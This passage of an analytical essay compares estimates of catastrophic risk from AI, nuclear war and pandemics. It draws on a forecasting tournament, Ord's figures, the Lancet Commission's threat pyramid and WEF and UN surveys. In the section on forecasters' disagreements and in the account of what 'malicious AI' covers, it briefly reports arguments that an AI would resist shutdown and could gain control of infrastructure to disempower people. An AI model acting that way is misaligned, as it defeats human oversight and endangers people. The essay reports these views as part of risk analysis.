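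Participants forecast temperatures and the progress of clean technology, but the institute's comparison of causes has no row for climate change. Without a figure for deaths from warming, the comparison cannot settle the dispute between Ord and his critics.

The ranking also depends on the time period. Both groups thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Superforecasters put the chances at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, and the specialists put them at 1% and 0.35%. For 2050, the specialists thought AI was the more likely cause, at 5% against 3.4% for nuclear weapons, while superforecasters still thought nuclear weapons were more likely. Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction only in the later periods. Their 2030 extinction figure for AI was one in a million, a tenth of their figure for nuclear weapons. Nuclear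 arsenals already exist, whereas most forecasters thought that an AI system capable of killing hundreds of millions of people was decades away.

### Comparison with Ord

The tournament's extinction totals of 6% and 1% are far below Ord's 1 in 6. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Ord's figure covers a slightly longer period and a broader outcome than extinction. For AI, Ord's estimate is 10% and the superforecasters' is 0.38%. The broader outcome could explain that difference only if unrecoverable collapse made up a very large part of Ord's 10%.

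Superforecasters disagreed with Ord about the ratios between risks as well as their size, although Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, says they agreed about the ratios. Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters thought it about five times as likely to cause extinction. They also reversed his order for the next two risks. Ord rates engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

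Like Ord, the participants seem to have expected the risk of extinction to fall after this century. Williams reports that the median superforecaster expected humanity to die out around the year 15,000, and the median expert around 6261. If the yearly risk stayed at the average implied by their forecasts for 2100, the chance of extinction would reach 50% much sooner, by about 7400 on the superforecasters' figures and 2900 on the experts'. As with Ord, there is little evidence for expecting the risk to fall, and participants disagreed about it among themselves.

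The institute also asked how participants would divide resources among the risks, which is closer to what the first section called priority for action. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, and of the time of 100 new researchers. People could therefore disagree tenfold about the danger from AI and still agree that it should get the most additional money. Both groups also gave AI the most when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave the most to reducing nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more in total but that AI was underfunded at present.

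### What the two groups disagreed about

The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from. The groups disagreed more where the record was thinner, and most about AI and engineered pathogens.

Nuclear weapons fall in between. The world has almost 80 years of experience with them, but forecasters could not agree on how to use it. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some applied the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut by which an event that has not happened in *n* years is unlikely to have a yearly probability above 3/*n*. With 77 years this gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which rules out very little. Others counted near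 misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and had to guess how close each one came to war. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. That disagreement may be why the groups' nuclear forecasts differed by a factor of only two for catastrophe but seven for extinction.

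AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but they differed far more about what would follow. The median specialist expected an advanced AI system, by a demanding technical definition, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

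In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Even if the two groups had agreed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the specialists' median would therefore still have been six times the superforecasters'.

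The remaining gap reflects different views of how people and machines would behave. Forecasters who gave higher estimates argued that an AI system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, that companies and armies would hand it control for efficiency, and that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Those who gave lower estimates expected regulation to work and governments to fight back, and thought AI would improve defences as well as attacks. These arguments were not new in 2022, and each side had already heard most of the other's.

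### Why few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, the median AI specialist's forecast of extinction by AI had fallen from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' forecast was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would not put much weight even on this change, since public discussion of AI safety during those months could have caused it. The groups' forecasts of extinction by engineered pathogens, which participants did not debate, diverged. Superforecasters cut theirs by a factor of ten, and specialists raised theirs slightly.

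Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence neutrally. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be proven wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is decent evidence about the worried participants, but weaker evidence about why the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts.

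Participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, described his experience in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and thought 59 questions were too many to discuss in depth. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants recalled waiting a week or more for replies from largely anonymous teammates. Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, saw experts cite Ord's book as an authority and superforecasters dismiss it as one random philosopher's opinion.

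The format was probably not the main problem. The institute later tried a better one, in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. At the start, some put the risk from AI at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly converged. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the matter, but even the most informative one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

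Their answers to two other questions were close. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of an AI disaster on the scale of extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics mostly thought the danger was further off. Their disagreement with the worried group about urgency is real, but it is much smaller than one would think from the 25% and 0.1% estimates alone.

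Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Some people seem to see the world as fragile and others as resilient, and a few months of arguing about AI would not change that.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Individual forecasts vary enormously around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an outside analysis of the tournament's data, excludes forecasts of exactly zero. Even among the rest, one in twenty forecasts for AI implies a risk of about one in a million or less by 2100.

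People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. In a parallel survey, the institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed them the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some respondents were picking the lowest number offered, so the second answer is not obviously better than the first. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the superforecasters or experts. They are probably less easily swayed, but an effect even a thousandth as large would change their figures by a factor of several hundred. The ranking of AI relative to nuclear weapons is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since participants answered both questions in the same format.

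One of several arguments about which group to believe is based on reciprocal scores. In both groups, participants with the best scores gave lower estimates. For extinction by AI, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, who numbered only five. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

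Self-selection could have made the figures too high or too low. Karger suspects some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. But three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the risks were not serious, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than their peers.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe, but his conclusions depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. A Lancet Commission later drew on the tournament in ranking threats to health. Karger advises trying both groups' forecasts and being unsure of any conclusion that holds for only one.

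### What the forecasters got right and wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-run questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, superforecasters and experts did not beat the very simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

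Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (reading of long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
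| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress in clean technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. That would explain how the two groups could be equally accurate overall while differing so much on particular subjects.

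The results favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but that does not by itself justify adopting their 3% estimate. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had thought the two groups equally credible on the pace of AI should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to one, but this would count much of the same evidence several times, because one burst of progress lay behind all four.

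However, a forecast of extinction depends on more than the pace of progress. The superforecasters had already put the risk at 1% if AGI came by 2070. Faster progress is a good reason to raise their original figure to about that, or higher if AGI comes much sooner. It is not evidence about whether people could keep control of such a system, which is what most of the remaining disagreement is about. When the institute went back to some of the participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

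The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found no significant correlation for any of the risks. Skill may still matter for forecasting extinction. Worried and unworried participants had given similar answers to most of the short-run questions, so the results could do little to show which group was more accurate. Many of those questions also concerned things that change slowly, where forecasters can do well by predicting more of the same. That approach would fail badly if AI did cause a sudden break with the past.

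The extinction forecasts may never be usefully tested. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a factor of only about 1.03. The questions for 2030 may be a better test. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

### The 2026 survey of AI-driven harm

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and has also run a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

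These figures look far more alarming than those of 2022, but they are for an event that needs to cause only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. One serious accident at a chemical plant could be enough. The tournament's threshold for catastrophe was about 16 million times as many deaths. Respondents most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Superforecasters gave the higher number here, so their low forecasts of extinction evidently do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

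In the same survey, the institute again asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, but not about extinction. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even the higher figure is slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, although progress over the next four years exceeded most of their forecasts. This does not prove that experts have become less worried, because the panel is a different group and the question is conditional, but it gives no sign that their fears have grown as AI has advanced.

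AI's rank among catastrophic risks depends heavily on how fast it progresses. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Respondents who gave AI a large share often argued that it is becoming so entangled with the other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI plays no part. Those who gave it a smaller share considered nuclear war and pandemics serious threats regardless of what happens with AI.

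## The Lancet Commission's ranking of threats to health

Four years later, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used the tournament's forecasts in a ranking, published in a medical journal, that also covers obesity and high blood pressure. It launched its report on 11 October 2026 at the World Health Summit in Berlin. The Commission's chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that estimates the causes of illness and death worldwide.

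AI was not among the threats the commission first named. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, changes in the age of populations, high body mass and antimicrobial resistance (germs that drugs no longer kill), and left room for others that might emerge. In a passage quoted in Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health*, Kanem and Murray explained that they wanted a long outlook period because action on slow threats such as climate change takes decades to have an effect. They chose 2025 to 2100, which also leaves much more time for an AI catastrophe than a two-year or ten-year outlook would.

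### Health loss that policy could prevent

The commission's unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as about 30 DALYs, and living for 30 years with a condition that takes away a tenth of a person's health counts as about three. Kanem said at the launch that Covid-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs worldwide (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*, Health Policy Watch).

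For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one and took the difference between them. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss, so the measure is a kind of expected loss that counts only the preventable part. Suppose a disease would cause 8 billion DALYs by 2100 if governments neglected it and 5 billion if they handled it well. Its score would be 3 billion.

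Kanem called the commission's definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", since it covers any large cause of future health loss that policy could change. The commission considered hundreds of candidates and kept 17.

### The pyramid

The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. At the top are the two that it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100: malicious AI, and nuclear war followed by famine. Below them are 15 "major catastrophic threats", which Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists in full:

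- Diseases and personal health: antimicrobial resistance, natural pandemics, obesity, high blood pressure, poor mental health, smoking, high alcohol use, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing.
- Wider conditions: climate change, air pollution, conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international aid for health.

Each of the 15 passes a threshold of one billion DALYs, about the loss from two Covid-19 pandemics. Dockrill applies the threshold to the avoidable loss, while Kanem applied it to the loss forecast in the commission's reference scenario, its central projection. The bottom level of the pyramid holds the many smaller causes of ill health.

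Press reports give the avoidable loss for six of the 17 threats. The figures below are from *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), by the Spanish news agency Europa Press.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025 to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion DALYs |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
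| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Malicious AI is at the top of the pyramid, but it would rank fourth at best by expected DALYs lost, behind obesity, poor education and inequality. Its expected loss is less than half that of obesity. The commission chose the top level by severity and the next level by DALYs, so a threat's position in the pyramid does not show how much health loss the commission expects from it.

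The figure for nuclear war corresponds to 133 million deaths, which is the death toll weighted by the probability of war. The kind of war the commission fears would kill far more people, but the commission considers it less likely than not.

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Ord's estimates support this. He gave a supervolcanic eruption a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Even if that catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths. At a generous 100 DALYs per death, that is 80 million DALYs, less than a tenth of the threshold. Eruptions that kill many people without threatening humanity's future would add to this total, but policy can do little to prevent eruptions.

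The commission left out mirror life for a different reason. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and some scientists fear they could be disastrous for human health. Nobody has made one, and Murray thought it was too early to include them, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the Washington think tank's summary of an interview with him. But nobody had made an AI system that could wipe out humanity either. The commission could include AI because forecasters had already quantified the risk, so its list partly reflects which speculative dangers someone had asked forecasters about.

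Engineered pandemics, which rank second in Ord's table, have no separate entry among the commission's 17 threats. The commission counts biological weapons made with the help of AI under malicious AI, and its entry for pandemics covers only natural ones. It is unclear where it would count a pathogen made without AI. The biological specialists in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. That is 80 million expected deaths, which even at 20 DALYs per death would put engineered pathogens at 1.6 billion DALYs, above the one billion threshold.

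### What "malicious AI" includes

The commission's report covers more than misuse of AI, although the label suggests only misuse and Kanem described the threat at the launch as malicious use of AI, "including to build biological weapons". The report's routes to disaster include pathogens designed with AI, attacks on governments and financial systems, and false AI output that spreads through medicine and politics. The last route it describes, quoted by Cribb (2026) in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". In this scenario, AI systems adopt goals of their own that lead them to disempower or kill people, perhaps after gaining access to financial networks or infrastructure.

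The commission's description of the threat therefore includes loss of control. Its probabilities almost certainly do too, because they come from forecasts of extinction by AI in general, and the tournament's worried participants wrote largely about loss of control. Press reports give no separate probability for misuse, but it must be lower than the total, possibly much lower.

A health minister who uses the ranking to set policy will probably read "malicious AI", think of terrorists, and try to keep dangerous biological information away from them. That would help with one of the routes but would do nothing about a system that is no longer under its developer's control.

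### Odds from 2022 in a report of 2026

No historical record shows how often AI kills everyone, so the commission relied on expert opinion and superforecasters. Anderson traced its odds of extinction by AI to the 2022 tournament: 0.4% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI specialists. (Cribb gives a collective figure of 10% for extinction, but this matches neither group's median, whereas Anderson's figures match both after rounding.)

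The commission's high ranking of AI therefore doesn't independently support the tournament's, because both rely on the same forecasts. Cribb thinks the commission expressed the fear of extinction more confidently than earlier work had, but he also reports that it called its own conclusion about the two extinction threats "tenuous". The commission's own description is more accurate, because IHME has decades of data on blood pressure and smoking but had no better evidence on AI than the forecasters did.

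By our own rough calculation, the total for AI is about what these odds imply. A 3% chance of killing 8 billion people is 240 million expected deaths. If each person loses about 40 healthy years, the loss is 9.6 billion DALYs, close to the reported 10.4 billion. However, this match depends on the assumed 40 years. The commission's own figures for nuclear war work out at about 70 DALYs per death, perhaps because a famine kills many young children and leaves many survivors ill. DALY estimates also usually measure an early death against a long standard lifespan. At 70 DALYs per death, the same 3% chance gives 16.8 billion.

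The table repeats the calculation for three estimates of the chance of extinction. It assumes that the best future has no risk, and it excludes AI disasters that leave survivors.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Loss at 40 DALYs per death | Loss at 70 DALYs per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters, 2022) | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 3% (AI specialists, 2022) | 9.6 billion | 16.8 billion |
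| 10% | 32 billion | 56 billion |

AI ranks roughly level with climate change on the superforecasters' odds, and well ahead of obesity if its probability is put at 10%. Its place on the list depends far more on whose probability the commission used than on anything IHME could model. Press reports do not include the commission's method for combining the two groups' forecasts.

The third row is not far-fetched. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Anderson points out that this is over three times what the specialists gave for the rest of the century. Other well-known estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and 99.99% from the safety researcher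 Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which would reverse the commission's ranking of the two. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

These people did not all estimate the same thing, and journalists quote them for their fame or their striking numbers, so they are a poor replacement for a survey. The tournament participants' poor record on AI progress is a better reason to revise the 2022 odds. Using the superforecasters' 1%, which assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, would bring the loss to between 3.2 and 5.6 billion DALYs. The case for revising the specialists' 3% is less clear, because the institute's 2026 panel gave no sign of growing concern.

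Better probability estimates might also change the order of AI and nuclear war. The two totals differ by only about 11%, a small gap compared with the sevenfold disagreement over one of the inputs. If every catastrophe short of extinction in the tournament's forecasts killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. The specialists' medians would imply 312 million and 104 million. The near tie in the commission's figures is therefore consistent with the superforecasters' medians but not the specialists', although the commission's totals are well above what the superforecasters' medians imply.

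Murray and Kanem want a permanent monitor to update the assessment, and Murray favours a yearly review. A year would make little difference to obesity's place in the ranking, but it could move AI several places, provided the commission paid for new forecasts instead of reusing the old ones.

### Obesity and nuclear war on one scale

DALYs have the great advantage of putting catastrophic risks and ordinary health problems on the same scale. The tournament could compare AI with nuclear weapons, but it could not show whether either deserves more attention than high blood pressure. Governments have to make such choices, and health ministries already use DALYs to do so. The scale also corrects a bias towards dramatic dangers, since it counts a year of life lost to diabetes the same as a year lost to a missile.

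DALYs do not count people who are never born, however, because a DALY is a year of healthy life that somebody loses. At 40 DALYs each, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would amount to 320 billion. The commission forecasts 246 billion DALYs from ordinary disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. On this scale, human extinction is only about 1.3 times as bad as 75 years of normal ill health, or 2.3 times at 70 DALYs per death. Someone with a person-affecting view of ethics may find that acceptable. Bostrom, who counts 10^16 future lives, would say the measure leaves out nearly everything that makes extinction worse than other disasters.

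Dockrill reports that better education lowers the projected burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth. The commission's method therefore counts the illness avoided through fewer births as a benefit of education, but it does not subtract the good years that those extra people would have had. By the same logic, human extinction would count as a health gain because it would end all disease. Nobody on the commission believes that, and giving extinction threats their own level at the top of the pyramid may be a way of acknowledging that DALYs cannot handle them.

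The threats also overlap. The commission worked out each threat's burden separately, and Dockrill warns that the totals cannot be added, because one person's ill health may count under several headings. Obesity raises blood pressure, for example, so a single stroke can count towards both. Counting this way gives broadly defined threats a higher rank. Income inequality affects health through almost everything else on the list, and the entry for obesity also includes poor diet and lack of exercise. Obesity would rank lower if its parts were listed separately, even though people's health would be the same.

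The method understates climate change most. Its 1.89 billion DALYs are the difference in harm between about 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming, and they cover only direct harms that researchers can already measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution. They leave out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, as Europa Press notes, and any loss after 2100. Most of what worries Kemp and colleagues, such as wars and failing food systems set off by warming, is hard to measure in this way. For AI, the commission accepted forecasters' opinions about an event without precedent. If it had asked the same forecasters how likely warming was to lead to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, they might have given a low figure, but even a 1% chance would mean 8 million expected deaths and, at 70 DALYs each, add 560 million DALYs. AI would still lead on the specialists' odds, but part of its fivefold lead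 over climate change arises because the commission counted forecast harms for AI and only measurable ones for climate change.

The totals also don't show where money would do the most good. The gap between the best and worst futures doesn't account for the cost of closing it, although Europa Press presents the gap as a guide to where investment can make the biggest difference. Policies against smoking have a long record, so a government can estimate what a tobacco tax will achieve. For AI, the best future assumes that somebody finds a way to reduce the risk, and nobody knows what that would cost or whether it would work. If reducing the risk turned out to be cheap, AI could deserve priority over obesity even if it accounted for half as many DALYs.

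## The World Economic Forum and United Nations surveys

The Lancet Commission needed a probability for AI before it could rank it. Surveys of leaders don't need one, because they ask people how serious they think each danger is and rank the average answers. Two such surveys came out in 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) in January and a United Nations (UN) report in September. In the Forum's survey, AI is near the bottom of one list and near the top of another.

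### The Forum's panel and its question

The World Economic Forum surveyed its network of decision-makers and experts in August and September 2025, and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses. About 38% of the respondents worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and 10% each in government and international organisations. Roughly half were 50 or older. The Forum looks for respondents with influence or expertise, not a record of accurate forecasts.

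Respondents scored 33 risks from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. Only 1,105 people scored any of the risks. Anyone who completed this part of the survey gave 66 scores, so many of the scores were probably quick impressions.

It is not entirely clear what the scores measure, because the Forum asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. Some respondents may have scored the harm an event would do if it happened, while others may have given a lower score to events they thought unlikely in the period. A pandemic would do much the same harm in two years as in ten, yet the vast majority of risks scored higher over the longer period. This suggests that many respondents took likelihood into account, though some may also have expected the harms to get worse.

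The Forum now defines a global risk as one that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This sounds stricter than the older wording, which required harm to only several countries or industries, but it still sets no numerical threshold. The definition of the AI entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is much looser. It covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, which includes everything from a lost job to human extinction.

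### From 30th place to 5th

AI ranked 30th over two years, with an average score of 3.50, and 5th over ten years, with 5.28. About half of the respondents scored it 6 or 7 over ten years, compared with about one in ten over two years.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
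| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| AI | 30 | 5 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5 | 12 |
| Economic confrontation between states | 1 | 19 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Earthquakes, volcanoes, asteroids and similar | 32 | 33 |

AI rises 25 places, the most of any risk, but biodiversity loss rises 24, and its average score increases by more than AI's. The concern about AI is also not new. The World Economic Forum notes that AI moved up only one place in the ten-year ranking from the previous year.

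Over a ten-year horizon, AI ranks well above both weapons hazards and infectious diseases in the World Economic Forum survey, leading each by at least 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Both rank just below economic confrontation, which averaged 4.57, so neither can have scored higher than that.

The 2022 tournament's forecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI as a cause of catastrophe by 2030, but they considered only mass deaths, while the Forum's respondents could count any harm from AI. The Forum's chapter on AI is mostly about unemployment, loss of purpose, false information and military mistakes. It also calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies, but it mainly describes a gradual shift of power rather than a sudden takeover.

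The Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank over the two-year horizon. Respondents may think the harm is still fairly distant, or they may regard AI as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation seems incomplete, because 4% of respondents to the same survey chose AI as the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, which put it 8th. About 1% each chose infectious diseases and weapons hazards.

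Four per cent is only about 50 people. A danger that worries a minority intensely can rank high when everyone names a single risk but low when everyone scores every risk, because most people give it a 2 or 3. AI could therefore come 8th on one question and 30th on the other, even though the two periods overlap. The answers are also more than a year old, which matters more for AI than for slower-changing risks such as earthquakes.

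### Where the lists draw their lines

The World Economic Forum has no single entry for climate change. It treats warming as a long-term force that contributes to several risks, including extreme weather, food and water shortages, and critical change to Earth systems such as collapsing ice sheets. Extreme weather and critical change to Earth systems both rank above AI over ten years. Merging those two into one entry would move AI up to fourth.

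The Forum also splits AI's harms among several entries, listing misinformation, cyber insecurity and online harms separately and counting jobs lost to automation under unemployment. A respondent worried mainly about fake videos and AI-assisted hacking could have given high scores to misinformation and cyber insecurity, which rank 2nd and 6th over two years, and a low score to AI itself. AI's 30th place therefore probably understates how much respondents worry about its effects.

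Engineered pandemics, Ord's second-largest risk, are even harder to find because they could come under any of four headings. The entry for infectious diseases includes the release of man-made pathogens, and the entry for weapons hazards includes biological weapons and laboratory accidents. Biotechnology falls under "frontier technologies", and a pathogen designed with AI could also count under AI. The weapons entry also covers both nuclear war and chemical plant accidents, so its rank can't show how respondents would have scored nuclear war alone.

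The Forum also asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI was in the top five in 20 countries and came first in three. In South-Eastern Asia as a whole it ranked 4th. These rankings are much higher than 30th place, but the respondents were thinking about their own economies, where job losses or foreign competition may seem more pressing than a global disaster.

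### The first UN survey

The United Nations (2024) asked over 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks, which it chose from more than 100 after reviewing over 40 risk reports. Respondents came from governments, companies, civil society and universities. They rated the likelihood and severity of each risk, and the UN combined the two into an "importance" score. Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN, could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk, and the UN averaged those three ratings to get a preparedness score.

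| Risk | Rank in importance | Importance | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technology | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven concentration of power | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 |

Scores in the middle of this list are close together. A new pandemic ranked five places above AI but scored only 1.1 points, or about 3%, higher. Weapons of mass destruction scored 0.1 points higher than AI. If AI's score had been 5% higher, it would have come 11th. Small differences in who happened to reply could easily produce gaps like these, so the survey is weak evidence that leaders in 2024 considered pandemics or nuclear weapons more important than AI. Climate inaction had a larger lead of 6.2 points,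 although AI still received 83% of its score.

The wording also helps climate change rank higher. "Climate change inaction" describes something governments are already failing to do, and 70% of respondents said it was already having a significant effect on a large part of humanity. People can more easily give a high likelihood to a present condition than to a future event. The five risks that respondents most often described as already happening were misinformation, inequality, geopolitical tensions, climate inaction and pollution, and all five were among the top seven for importance.

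For AI, by contrast, respondents most often expected harm in the near future. About 42% expected its effects between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period, just ahead of a new pandemic at 41%.

The UN's category is also wider than the Forum's, because it combines AI with other frontier technologies. The Forum's respondents ranked the risk from those other technologies last over a two-year horizon and 25th over ten years. If the UN's respondents agreed, an entry for AI alone might have scored higher. Worries about powerful technology companies had a separate entry.

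The UN also picked out 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important but thought institutions were poorly prepared for. The list includes AI, pandemics and biorisks. It leaves out climate inaction, which ranked first for importance, because respondents gave institutions their highest preparedness score for it. Large-scale war and weapons of mass destruction are also missing. The list comes closer than the importance ranking to measuring priority for action, although the survey did not ask how much good any particular programme would do.

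### War, climate and AI in 2026

For its second report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries, asking about the same number of risks as before. Climate inaction still ranked first in importance. Concern about AI, frontier technologies and the concentration of power rose sharply, while biorisks and new pandemics fell most in perceived importance.

Climate inaction was rated the most important risk, but some news coverage gave the impression that war had taken first place. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article, opens by putting large-scale war at the top of experts' list of fears and reports that it climbed 16 places in the rankings. The article gives climate inaction's top rating further down. EcoAvant's *Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026), a Spanish report published two days later, said in its headline that neither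 war nor AI had displaced climate inaction.

The two accounts refer to different measures. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that war rose 16 places in *imminence*, or how soon respondents expect a risk to affect a large part of humanity. War was already 10th in importance in 2024, so it could not have risen 16 places on that measure. About 36% of respondents now expect a large-scale war to affect a large part of humanity within one year, and 76% within seven.

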